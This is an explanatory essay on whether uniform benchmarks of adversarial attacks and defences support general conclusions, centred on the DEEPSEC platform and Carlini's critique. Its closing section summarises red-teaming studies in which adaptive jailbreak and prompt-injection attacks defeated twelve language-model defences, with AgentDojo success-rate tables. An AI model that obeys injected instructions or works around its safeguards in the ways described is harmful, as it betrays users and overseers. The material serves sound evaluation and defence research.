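# Can large uniform benchmarks of adversarial attacks and defences support general conclusions?

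## What does a benchmark of attacks and defences measure?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning models and ways to withstand them. Its central object is the adversarial example, an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. For example, an altered photograph of a cat still looks like a cat to a person, but an image classifier (a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories) labels it a lorry. An attack is a procedure for finding such inputs. A defence is any change to a model, its training or the software around it that is meant to make attacks fail.

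*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology report of the US standards institute NIST, mentions attacks on spam filters as early as 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective method that also worked on neural networks. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes as each pixel changes, to find which tiny alterations do the most damage. Hundreds of attacks and defences followed, and researchers wanted to compare them all in one place.

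A uniform platform is an attempt to do that, using software and a protocol to test many attacks and defences under the same rules. Its attack suite is the fixed set of attacks it runs against every defence. The output is a large table of scores, from which the platform's builders usually draw general findings. A 2019 dispute over one such platform, DEEPSEC, was largely about whether its findings followed from its table. To judge that for any platform, we need to know what the numbers in its table estimate.

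### What the attacker may do

Testing a defence requires a threat model, which states what the attacker wants and what the rules are. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide by researchers who had broken many published defences, divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. For example, the owner of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

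For image classifiers, the attacker's capability is normally a perturbation budget, ε. The attacker may replace a picture $x$ with any picture $x'$ within distance ε of $x$. One common distance, called ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Other distances are the number of altered pixels (ℓ0) and the Euclidean length of the whole change (ℓ2). The budget has to be small enough that the correct label stays the same, because otherwise the model's changed answer may not be a mistake.

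The threat model also determines what counts as breaking a defence. If the designers claim robustness to changes with an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.5, an adversarial example that is small only in the ℓ∞ norm may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute their claim, as Carlini and colleagues point out.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. With white-box access, the attacker knows everything about it, including its parameters (the numbers it learned in training). With black-box access, the attacker can only send the model inputs and observe the outputs. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calls white-box attacks unrealistic against most real-world systems, because their owners guard the parameters closely. This is a fair point about deployment, but evaluators assume white-box access because they want to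 know how well the system resists the worst adversary, and because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Robustness under white-box access therefore implies robustness under black-box access, but the reverse does not hold.

A transfer attack is computed on one model and replayed unchanged on another. It often works because different models tend to make similar mistakes, but when it fails, the reason may only be that the two models were too different. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, describe a defended model that lost almost no accuracy under a transfer attack but had 0% accuracy under direct attack.

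An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it is meant to defeat. An evaluator with access to every parameter of a model can still run a non-adaptive attack, such as an off-the-shelf one with default settings, which Carlini and colleagues consider nearly worthless as a test. A small adaptation can be enough to weaken a defence. The defence AAA, for example, distorts the scores that a classifier returns to mislead attackers who search by repeated queries, and one version was claimed to be robust to adaptive attacks. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports an attack that switches between pushing the score down and pushing it up, because the distortion cannot mislead both kinds of step at once. Accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5%.

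Gradient masking is the classic reason why standard attacks fail on a weak defence. Some defences add noise to the model, or a processing step through which no useful gradient passes. An attack that follows the gradient then searches in a useless direction and misses adversarial examples that a different search could find. An attack with gradients has strictly more information than one without them, so if the gradient-free attack does better, something is probably masking the gradient.

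### Robust accuracy, and why attacks overestimate it

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Averages of this sort are poor at revealing rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion: a million random trials have a chance of just under 0.1% of hitting a failure. An attacker does not sample at random and goes looking for the failure. Hence the standard measure is robust accuracy, which combines an average with a worst case. For a model $f$, inputs $x$ with correct labels $y$, and a distance $D$, it is

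$$R(\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}[f(x')=y]\Big].$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y]$ is 1 if the model classifies $x'$ correctly and 0 if it does not. The minimum over $x'$ is therefore 1 only if the model is right on every permitted version of the picture, and 0 otherwise. The attacker chooses the perturbation but not the original picture, so the formula takes the minimum over $x'$ and then the average over inputs, written $\mathbb{E}$. $R(\varepsilon)$ is the estimand, the population quantity that a measured score is meant to estimate.

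Equivalently, robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs for which the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification is larger than ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition because it gives a curve of robust accuracy across all budgets.

No one can compute the minimum by brute force. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. If each value can move by up to 8 steps either way, the picture has roughly $10^{3780}$ permitted versions. So evaluators run an attack $a$, which searches for a while and returns one candidate, $a(x)$. Provided the candidate stays within the budget, it is one of the versions over which the minimum runs, and therefore

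$$\mathbf{1}[f(a(x))=y] \;\ge\; \min_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y].$$

Accuracy under any actual attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, for each input and therefore on average. If the attack misses an adversarial example that exists, the benchmark counts the model as robust on an input where it is vulnerable, so search errors can only raise the score. Ordinary test accuracy can be too high or too low because of sampling error. Adding test inputs reduces that error but does not correct the overestimate caused by a weak attack.

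The literature does not always distinguish the two quantities. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces the term "robust accuracy" to a usage in which it means accuracy under one fixed-step attack by projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes repeated steps along the gradient and moves the picture back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. A PGD score is an upper bound on $R(\varepsilon)$, and the gap between them depends on the defence.

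A model's measured robustness can be much higher than its true robustness. Uesato and colleagues call this gap the model's obscurity to an attack, and they put lower limits on it by attacking five published defences with stronger methods. One defence, a denoiser that cleans pictures before classification, had scored 75% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but its accuracy fell to 0% under the stronger attack. The accuracy of a defence based on randomness fell from 36% to below 1%. In both cases, nearly all of the measured robustness was due to the earlier attacks missing adversarial examples that existed.

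### Ten images and two attacks

A platform runs several attacks, and the way it combines their results can by itself change the score by a lot. For example, a model might correctly classify ten images when they aren't attacked. Attack A succeeds on images 1 to 4, and attack B on images 3 to 7.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
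| Under attack A | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | right | 60% |
| Under attack B | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | 50% |
| Under whichever attack works | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | 30% |

Mean accuracy over the two attacks is 55%. Accuracy under the stronger attack, B, is 50%. If an image counts as correct only when both attacks fail on it, accuracy is 30%, because only images 8, 9 and 10 meet that condition.

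All three figures are calculated correctly, but they describe different attackers. The 55% is the average accuracy against an attacker who picks A or B at random and doesn't try the other. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, objected to averages of this kind because no real attacker would proceed that way. The 50% is the accuracy against an attacker who must pick one attack for all ten images. The 30% is the accuracy against an attacker who tries both on each image and keeps whichever succeeds, which any white-box attacker can do. Only this last figure follows the definition of robust accuracy, which takes the minimum image by image. It is still an upper bound, since a third attack might succeed on image 8.

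The mean can also rise when the defence hasn't improved. If we add an attack C that never succeeds, the mean over attacks rises from 55% to 70%, though the model is exactly as vulnerable as before. The image-by-image figure stays at 30%, and adding attacks can never raise it. In practice the gap between the strongest single attack and the image-by-image minimum is often much smaller than 20 points, as Carlini and colleagues note, but they still recommend the minimum.

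Ten images are too few for a precise estimate. If three of the ten survive, the survival rate in the population under the same two attacks could, at 95% confidence, be as high as about 61%. Scionis and colleagues use 1,000 images for each model, which reduces the margin to about three percentage points either way. That margin accounts for the random choice of images but not for adversarial examples the attacks failed to find.

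A jailbreak is an attack through the prompt that is intended to get around the restrictions on a language model's outputs. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attack goals that count as met under a stated rule for counting attempts. An image model's label can be checked mechanically against the correct one, but with text a judge, which may be a person, a rule or a model, has to decide whether the output fulfils the attacker's goal. As long as the judge does not count failures as successes, the argument about bounds still applies, and the measured success rate is a lower bound on what the best permitted attack would achieve.

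### What a table of results can prove

People draw three kinds of general conclusion from benchmark tables: that a defence can be broken, that one method is better than another, and that something is true of all defences or all attacks.

A successful attack proves that a defence can be broken, because the proof requires only one permitted input on which the model fails. Anybody with the model can check that input, and the result holds even if the attack was badly tuned. If the attack succeeds on 70% of the test images, robust accuracy on the full test set is at most 30%, and no later discovery can raise that limit.

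A single successful attack can also refute a universal statement. For example, "all of these defences give some protection" is false if an attack reduces the robustness of any one of them to 0%. Carlini used this reasoning to reject DEEPSEC's conclusion that all defences are "more or less" effective, because known attacks left most of them with no robustness. But successful attacks cannot establish a universal statement about an open-ended class of defences, since breaking twenty of them does not prove that the next one will break.

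Failed attacks are much weaker evidence. A robust defence has to withstand every permitted attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and a suite contains only a handful, so a failed attack doesn't prove robustness. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether the evaluation would have detected adversarial inputs if the model had them. A replayed transfer attack often would not have, but a well-tuned adaptive attack by people who tried hard to break the defence may have been likely to, and its failure is then some evidence of robustness.

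Comparing methods is the most common use of these tables and the hardest to justify. Each score is an upper bound that exceeds the true value by an unknown amount, so the method with the higher score may have the lower true value. In the original evaluations that Uesato and colleagues re-examined, a defence called PixelDefend scored 75% on CIFAR-10, and adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels, scored 47%. Stronger attacks reversed the ranking. PixelDefend fell below 10%, while the new bound for adversarial training was only "below 47%".

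Even the new order, with adversarial training above PixelDefend, is not strictly proven, because a robust accuracy "below 47%" could be 5%. The record since then supports it. After years in which stronger attacks defeated many other defences, Vassilev and colleagues still list adversarial training among the few classes of defence that have proven resilient. Proving the order would require a lower bound for adversarial training that lies above PixelDefend's upper bound. Attacks cannot supply that lower bound. It can come only from certified robustness, which is a proven lower bound on robust accuracy for a stated threat model.

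A comparison between models also holds only for the perturbation budget, ε, used to make it. One model can have higher robust accuracy than another at small budgets but lower accuracy at large ones. When Scionis and colleagues moved ε away from a leading leaderboard's reference value, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking under the ℓ2 distance.

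## What did DEEPSEC conclude, and why were its conclusions disputed?

Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) built *DEEPSEC* to compare many attacks and defences at once. They presented the platform at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, and published its code. Carlini presented his critique of *DEEPSEC* as a poster at the same conference.

There was a good case for building such a platform. Researchers who proposed a defence usually tested it against a few attacks, on models and settings they had chosen themselves, and published results often contradicted one another, as PixelDefend's two very different scores did. Ling and colleagues wanted a platform that was uniform, so that all methods faced the same conditions; comprehensive, so that it covered the main attacks and defences; informative, with measures beyond the success rate; and extensible, so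 that other researchers could add methods. The abstract of *DEEPSEC* lists the questions they hoped to settle, including which attacks transfer best, which defences are most effective, and whether several defences together are more robust than one.

Carlini agreed with DEEPSEC's aim. In an unfinished draft of the critique, he wrote that a sound survey of this kind would help designers decide which attacks to run against their defences and which defences to try their attacks on. He thought that someone might one day use DEEPSEC's framework to carry out such a survey. He objected to how the platform produced its numbers and to what its builders concluded from them.

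### How the platform produced its scores

DEEPSEC contains 16 attacks and 13 defences. Ten of the defences are meant to keep the classifier's answer correct on altered pictures. The other three are detectors, which are meant to flag altered pictures so that the system can reject them. The experiments use CIFAR-10 and MNIST. MNIST is a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits.

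The instructions that Ling and colleagues published with the code describe four steps:

1. Train an undefended model on each dataset and pick clean test pictures at random.
2. Run every attack on the undefended model and save the adversarial examples.
3. Train a defended version of the model for each defence.
4. Feed the saved adversarial examples to the defended models and count the correct answers.

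This design saves computation, because each attack runs only once per dataset instead of once per defence. It also looks fair, since every defence is tested on the same images. But those images are made without using the defended models, so every score in the main table is the result of a transfer attack.

The platform replayed only those adversarial examples that had fooled the undefended model. That model therefore has an accuracy of 0% on them by construction, and any other model is likely to look better. For example, the same network trained again from a different random start, with no defence at all, would make slightly different mistakes and so score above 0%.

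The defended models had an average accuracy of 58.4% on CIFAR-10. Ling and colleagues observed that most defended models did better than the undefended one, and suggested that all state-of-the-art defences are "more or less effective" against existing attacks. In their table, they marked NAT, a simple form of adversarial training that uses single-step attacks, as having the highest average accuracy on CIFAR-10. They also reported findings on the transfer of attacks between models, the performance of detectors and the value of combining defences.

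### Attacks on the wrong model

Carlini's most basic objection was to replaying saved adversarial examples on defended models. His draft gives the example of a computer designed to store the bytes of each number in an unusual order. Existing malware would all fail on this computer because its writers had assumed the usual order, but the computer would be no more secure, since an attacker could rewrite the malware. Saved adversarial examples may fail on a defended model for an equally superficial reason.

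Ling and colleagues described their tests as "non-adaptive and white-box". Carlini replied that a white-box test must run the attack on the defended model, even if it does not adapt the attack to that defence. DEEPSEC's attacker had full access to the undefended model but no access to the defended one, and could not even submit a test image to it. Carlini therefore called the analysis non-adaptive, black-box, zero-query and transfer-only.

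By 2019 there was direct evidence that this difference could be large. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences, several of which DEEPSEC also includes, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their new attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the other partially, within the threat models that the defences' designers had stated.

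### Faulty code and missing error bars

Some of the attacks were also weaker than they should have been. The clearest case is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), one of the simplest attacks. It takes a single step of the full permitted size:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is, and the sign of its gradient determines whether the attacker makes each pixel lighter or darker. On MNIST with ε = 0.3 and pixel values from 0 to 1, Ling and colleagues reported a success rate of 30.4% against the undefended model. Carlini's implementation reached 66% on the same model.

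The draft of the critique gives a slightly lower figure, 61%, and explains how Carlini checked it. He copied the parameters of DEEPSEC's model into a different software library and confirmed that both versions gave the same answers, with the same confidence, on every training and test picture. He then ran the FGSM attack from CleverHans, an established open-source collection of attacks, on the copy and fed the resulting pictures to the original model, which they also fooled 61% of the time. This check is hard to dispute because it tests the pictures directly on the original model.

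He found a similar problem with JSMA, an attack that alters only a few pixels. DEEPSEC's version succeeded on 76% of pictures, and the CleverHans version on 95%. DEEPSEC also reported success rates of 75.6% for BIM and 82.4% for PGD, two attacks that take many small steps, where earlier work had reported 100% for both. That comparison is looser because the earlier work attacked a different model, but it is at least suspicious that PGD failed on about a sixth of pictures against an undefended MNIST model at ε = 0.3.

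One of the defences had problems too. PAT is DEEPSEC's name for adversarial training with PGD, the method that Madry and colleagues had published in 2018. Carlini found three departures from the original:

- Madry and colleagues train only on adversarial examples, whereas DEEPSEC mixes in clean pictures.
- The original method needs a large network, and DEEPSEC uses a small one.
- The original training takes 83 passes through the data, and DEEPSEC stops after 20.

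These departures may explain why a weaker form of adversarial training outperformed PAT in DEEPSEC, contrary to earlier results. Carlini says only that they "possibly" do, and the critique includes no corrected run to test this. Whatever the cause, DEEPSEC tested a version of PAT that differs from the published one in its loss, network and training time, so a low score is poor evidence against the published method.

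He examined four attacks and one defence and found a significant fault in every one. Five implementations are too few to estimate how many of the other 24 had faults, but the results are reason enough to check any of them before relying on it. The draft also lists settings that differ between the paper and the code. For example, the paper gives ε = 0.05 for a variant of FGSM with a random first step, while the instructions with the code suggest 0.1. Ling and colleagues have since restructured the code, so running it today might not reproduce the 2019 table.

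DEEPSEC's results also lacked error bars. When Carlini ran its FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, so a single run could easily fall anywhere between 19% and 46%. If a second attack varied as much, the difference between one run of each would have a standard deviation of $6.8\sqrt{2} \approx 9.6$ points, and a gap would have to be about 19 points to be clearly more than chance. Carlini pointed out that many of the gaps between attacks in DEEPSEC's table are smaller than that.

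The spread is also oddly large. Even if each run used a fresh sample of 1,000 pictures, the choice of pictures would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points, so something else must have changed between runs. The critique doesn't identify it. But this noise cannot explain the weak FGSM result, because 66% is almost five standard deviations above the average of the 16 runs.

### 134 pictures against 1,000

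A weak attack usually makes a defence look better than it is. DEEPSEC excludes any attack that fails on the undefended model, which makes this effect harder to predict and led to the strangest comparison in the table.

LLC and ILLC are attacks that push a picture towards the class to which the model gives the lowest probability. LLC does so in one step, and ILLC in many small steps. The paper that introduced them had found ILLC to be much stronger. Yet in DEEPSEC's table the defended models have an average accuracy of 39.4% under LLC and 58.7% under ILLC, which makes LLC look stronger. Accuracy is lower under LLC for all but one of the defended models, often by more than 20 percentage points.

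The reason is the number of pictures behind each percentage. On CIFAR-10, LLC fooled the undefended model on only 134 of 1,000 pictures, and the platform replayed only those 134. ILLC fooled it on all 1,000. The figures for PAT look like this:

| | LLC | ILLC |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures attacked on the undefended model | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Adversarial examples that fooled it and went on to PAT | 134 | 1,000 |
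| Share of these that also fooled PAT | 38.8% | 16.3% |
| Number that fooled both models | 52 | 163 |
| Share of the original 1,000 | 5.2% | 16.3% |

The percentages in the third row are conditional probabilities with different conditions. To put the attacks on a common footing, we have to multiply by the chance of getting past the undefended model in the first place:

$$\Pr(\text{fools both}) = \Pr(\text{fools undefended}) \times \Pr(\text{fools PAT} \mid \text{fools undefended}).$$

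This is 0.134 × 0.388 ≈ 0.052 for LLC and 1 × 0.163 = 0.163 for ILLC. The ranking reverses, and ILLC fools PAT on about three times as many pictures as LLC.

The 52 is a minimum, because nobody tested the other 866 LLC pictures on PAT. Some of them might have fooled PAT even though they had failed on the undefended model. If 111 of them had, or about 13%, the two attacks would have tied. This is possible, because a defended model also gets some unaltered pictures wrong. So the table doesn't show which attack would fool PAT more often over all 1,000 pictures. Ling and colleagues could have found out by testing all the LLC pictures on PAT. They could also have compared the two attacks on the 134 pictures where both had worked.

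The calculation also matters for judging the defence. PAT is known to fail on 52 of the 1,000 pictures, which establishes only that its robust accuracy on them is at most 94.8%. Its accuracy of 61.2% under LLC is not an upper bound on robust accuracy, because it was measured only on pictures that had already proved vulnerable on another model.

### What went into the average

The 58.4% combines many scores of this kind, each from its own number of pictures, across different threat models. Carlini explained that a score of 60% means an attacker fails 60% of the time if they pick a distance at random, with probabilities of 50% for ℓ∞, 45% for ℓ2 and 5% for ℓ0, and then pick one of the attacks for that distance at random. His probabilities are slightly off, because the table has 11 rows for ℓ∞, 7 for ℓ2 and 1 for ℓ0, which gives about 58%, 37% and 5%. But his objection doesn't depend on the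 exact probabilities, which only reflect how many attacks of each type the platform happened to include.

Many of the tests also fell outside what the defences were designed to withstand. Madry and colleagues designed their CIFAR-10 defence, which DEEPSEC calls PAT, for ℓ∞ changes below 0.031 (about 8/255). DEEPSEC tested PAT with attacks built for other distance measures. It also studied ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10, roughly three and six times the usual size. According to Carlini's draft, people often have trouble recognising a CIFAR-10 image with noise of size 0.1.

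Elsewhere, the paper uses budgets of up to 0.6. With ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture solid grey, because every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of mid-grey. With ε = 0.6, an attacker can set every pixel to any value from 0.4 to 0.6, which is enough to draw a faint version of any other picture. The original label may then be wrong.

These problems bias the scores in different directions. Replaying attacks made for another model and averaging over weak attacks both tend to make a defence look too good. Oversized budgets and testing only on pictures that had already fooled another model make it look too bad. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel, and they would affect different defences by different amounts. The 58.4% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on robustness.

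### The reply

Carlini also raised his objections in public threads on the project's GitHub page, where the DEEPSEC team pointed out that their paper says it assumes a non-adaptive setting. They argued that adaptive attacks depend on the skill of the person who designs them, and that nobody can prove a particular one is the best.

This is a reasonable argument for leaving out adaptive attacks. If one defence faces a well-designed attack and another a mediocre one, the comparison is no longer uniform, and uniformity was the point of the platform. But the argument doesn't answer the objection to replaying old images. DEEPSEC could have run the same unmodified attacks directly on every defended model, instead of replaying old images or inventing a new attack for each defence. This approach is still non-adaptive and needs no special skill from the evaluator, but it gives the attacker access to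 the right model. It would have taken more computing time and been awkward for defences with a processing step that passes no useful gradient, although attacks that only query the model can still run on those.

In his reply, Carlini accepted the table as evidence about transfer, but asked that the paper include this qualification with every general claim. This left a much narrower dispute over whether readers would understand the phrase "all state-of-the-art defenses" as referring only to tests with replayed adversarial examples. Measuring transfer is legitimate, and a defender whose opponents can only replay old examples would want to know the result. But most readers would not understand the phrase that way, and an earlier sentence about the setting doesn't help someone who reads only the findings.

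### Which findings survive

Known attacks had already refuted the claim that all defences are more or less effective. Limited to transferred attacks, the claim is that most defended models correctly classified many pictures that had fooled the undefended model. The table supports this, but it's a small result because the undefended model had to score zero on those pictures. Measuring how much of the improvement came from the defences would require testing a second undefended model on the same pictures and subtracting its score. If that model scored 50%, for example, the defences would account for only 8.4 points of the 58.4-point improvement.

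NAT's first place on CIFAR-10 does not show that it is the most robust defence, since Carlini cites earlier attacks under which NAT had lower accuracy than the method of Madry and colleagues for every distance. The result is slightly better evidence about transfer, because every defence in a given row of the table faces the same pictures, which makes comparisons along the row fair apart from noise. With only 134 pictures, the margin of error is about eight points either way. NAT, as DEEPSEC trained it, had the highest average accuracy over this mixture of replayed attacks. Ranking defences by their worst row would measure something different. The comparison with PAT is of little use in either case, because PAT's training contained errors.

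The conclusion by Ling and colleagues that holds up best is that most defences claimed to be universally applicable can withstand only limited types of attack under restricted settings. It holds as a refutation of the claims to universality, because a replayed picture that fools a defended model is a real failure of that model, however weak the attack code. The picture must still show what its label says, which the larger budgets put in doubt, and the defence must have been claimed to protect against that kind of change. The table does not show that these defences withstand even the limited types of attack, because a direct attack of the same type might have succeeded.

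Ling and colleagues also reported that ℓ∞ attacks transfer much better than ℓ2 and ℓ0 attacks. Carlini objects in a draft that the suite has only one ℓ0 attack, so a conclusion about ℓ0 attacks in general has very little support. Several of the ℓ2 attacks look for the smallest change that causes a mistake and stop there. The first model only just misclassifies the resulting image, and a slightly different model may well classify it correctly. The ℓ∞ attacks typically use much more of their budget. The result holds for these attacks at these settings, but the difference in transfer might come mostly from when the attacks stop rather than from how they measure distance.

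Ling and colleagues also reported that their experiments confirm a trade-off between how often an attack succeeds and how hard its changes are to notice. This finding concerns attacks on the undefended model, so the replay doesn't affect it. In one sense the trade-off needs no experiment, because a large budget includes every change that a small one allows, so the best attack within the large budget can never do worse. An experiment can show how steep the trade-off is, but only if the attacks work properly. An FGSM that succeeds 30% of the time when it could succeed 66% of the time gives a wrong estimate of it. Carlini's draft adds that some of the attacks have no fixed budget and should always succeed eventually. For those, the useful measurement is how large a change they needed.

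The findings about detectors are weaker, because the rankings don't hold even for replayed attacks. Ling and colleagues reported that all the detection methods perform comparably and that LID has the highest average detection rate. A detector gives each picture a suspicion score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more adversarial examples but also raises more false alarms on clean pictures, so detectors can be compared meaningfully only at equal false-alarm rates. According to Carlini's draft, the false-alarm rates in DEEPSEC's table ranged from 1.5% to 9.0%. The platform also adjusted the thresholds separately for each attack, whereas a real defender has to choose a threshold before knowing which attack will come.

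DEEPSEC also found that larger perturbations are not necessarily easier to detect. This can still refute the rule that larger perturbations are always easier to detect, provided the detector's threshold stayed the same, but it should not be taken to show what an attacker gains from a larger budget. Carlini noticed that in the same table, an MNIST attacker does worse with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. A competent attacker would make the smaller change and leave the rest of the budget unused. The draft attributes the anomaly to FGSM, which always takes one step of the full size.

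Finally, Ling and colleagues concluded that combining defences cannot improve overall protection but can raise the lower bound of what the individual defences achieve. Both claims may accurately describe the scores for replayed attacks on the combinations they tried. But "cannot" is too strong, because a few unsuccessful combinations don't rule out a better one. "Lower bound" is also misleading, because it refers to the lowest score among the attacks in the suite, and raising that score does not guarantee any minimum level of robustness. An attacker with access to the combined system could attack all of its parts together, which the replayed adversarial examples don't do because they were computed on a model with no defence.

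## Can one fixed set of attacks show how robust a defence is?

If Ling and colleagues had fixed everything Carlini objected to, each DEEPSEC score would have been a valid upper bound on robust accuracy. The scores could still have been far above the true value, because the attacks were public before anyone designed the defence.

A designer who knows the suite can score well on it without making the model robust. For example, if a platform replays saved attack images, a "defence" could simply store those images with their correct labels. It would score 100%, but any new attack would work as well as it did without the defence. This is an extreme case, but a designer who tries many ideas and keeps whichever does best against the standard attacks can, to a lesser degree, also fit the defence to those attacks without meaning to.

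The measured accuracy is $U = R + g$, where $R$ is the true robust accuracy and $g \ge 0$ is the share of inputs for which adversarial examples exist but the suite finds none. Selecting for a high $U$ favours both a high $R$ and a high $g$, and the table doesn't show which of them the designer has raised. A model tuned repeatedly on its test set has the same problem. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* makes this comparison, saying that an adaptive attack has to come after the defence is completely specified, like a final run on the test data, and that any later change to the defence calls for a new attack.

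*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) states an informal "no-free-lunch theorem": for any attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it. An attack that tried every permitted input would be an exception, but nobody can run one.

### Thirteen defences, most of them already tested adaptively

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) contains a good example of a large $g$. Thermometer encoding is a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, a step through which no useful gradient passes. Its designers wrote a special attack for it, and under that attack the defence, combined with adversarial training, kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Their own results gave reason to doubt the attack, because adversarial examples transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%,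 and a good white-box attack should never do worse than a transfer attack. The 2018 paper's new attack reduced accuracy to 30%, so $g$ had been at least 50 percentage points. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so the encoding had made the model less robust, apparently because the model had trained against the weaker attack.

The same paper lists five warning signs of this kind. Researchers then began to treat the list as a test, and assumed that a defence with none of the signs was free of gradient masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that the signs don't cover every case, so passing the test is not conclusive. A fixed suite of attacks can miss cases in much the same way.

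According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of designers who tested their defences adaptively rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and attacked each one within its designers' stated threat model. Ten of the thirteen papers included an adaptive evaluation, but all thirteen defences turned out to be weaker than claimed, and the attacks that showed this were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. A common fault was reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without considering what was needed to beat the new one.

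How far the defences fell short of their claims varied widely. Several fell to about 0% accuracy under attack. Mixup Inference, which averages a model's answers over blends of the input with other pictures, fell from 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same model without it. ME-Net kept 15%, and Tramèr and colleagues consider its underlying model somewhat robust.

They picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so we can't infer from the result what share of all published defences would fail. But they reported every defence they had initially selected, so they didn't leave out any that they failed to break. For twelve of the thirteen papers, the defence's authors confirmed the findings.

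Two of the thirteen defences show why one attack strategy could not have broken them all. The first, k-Winners-Take-All, makes each layer of the network keep only its $k$ largest signals and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture alters which signals are kept, so the model's output changes abruptly, and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the output a short distance away. Tramèr and colleagues instead followed a smoothed gradient, estimated from 20,000 small perturbations of the input. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.0% to 0.16%.

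The second, The Odds are Odd, is a detector. It adds random noise to a picture and checks how much the model's class scores move. They should move a little for clean pictures and a lot for adversarial ones. The attacker's difficulty here is passing this check, not the gradient. Some standard attacks stop at the smallest change that works, and produce pictures that are too sensitive to noise. Others, such as PGD, produce pictures that are less sensitive to noise than clean ones, which is also detectable. The attack that worked instead aimed to match the class scores of a clean picture from another class. It reduced accuracy to 17%, and to 0% once it also averaged over the detector's noise. Somebody who had applied the method used against k-Winners-Take-All, with its usual goal of making the model as wrong as possible, would probably have concluded that the detector worked.

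No single strategy in Tramèr and colleagues' paper would have worked against all thirteen defences. AutoAttack, the leading automated suite of the time, only partly broke two defences that the hand-designed attacks broke completely. Tramèr and colleagues conclude from such cases that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, though thirteen examples can't prove this.

### Twelve language-model defences

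Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that research on language models mostly hadn't started from these lessons. Designers were testing defences on fixed collections of old attack prompts, or with generic automated attacks that used little computing power. Part of the reason may be that the problem is harder for language models. *Position* (2025), an essay on adversarial research with these models, points out that a general-purpose model has no single well-defined task to secure.

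The study re-tested twelve defences against jailbreaks or against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email. The defences use special wording in the prompt, extra training on known attacks, separate filter models, or checks that depend on a secret the attacker is assumed not to know. Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence with the methods they thought most likely to succeed, choosing from gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and attacks by human participants. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, used the original papers' benchmarks where they could, and checked successful attacks by hand.

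The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the twelve defences. Under the new tests, they were above 90% for most. The rate rose from 2% to 96% for MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, and reached 100% for Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks.

The AgentDojo results are more informative than these headline figures. In this benchmark, a model uses tools such as email and a calendar to do office tasks, and some of the text it reads may come from an attacker. The table gives attack success rates for two underlying models. "Static" is an attack that comes with the benchmark, and "adaptive" is the evolutionary search, which could query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario.

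| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
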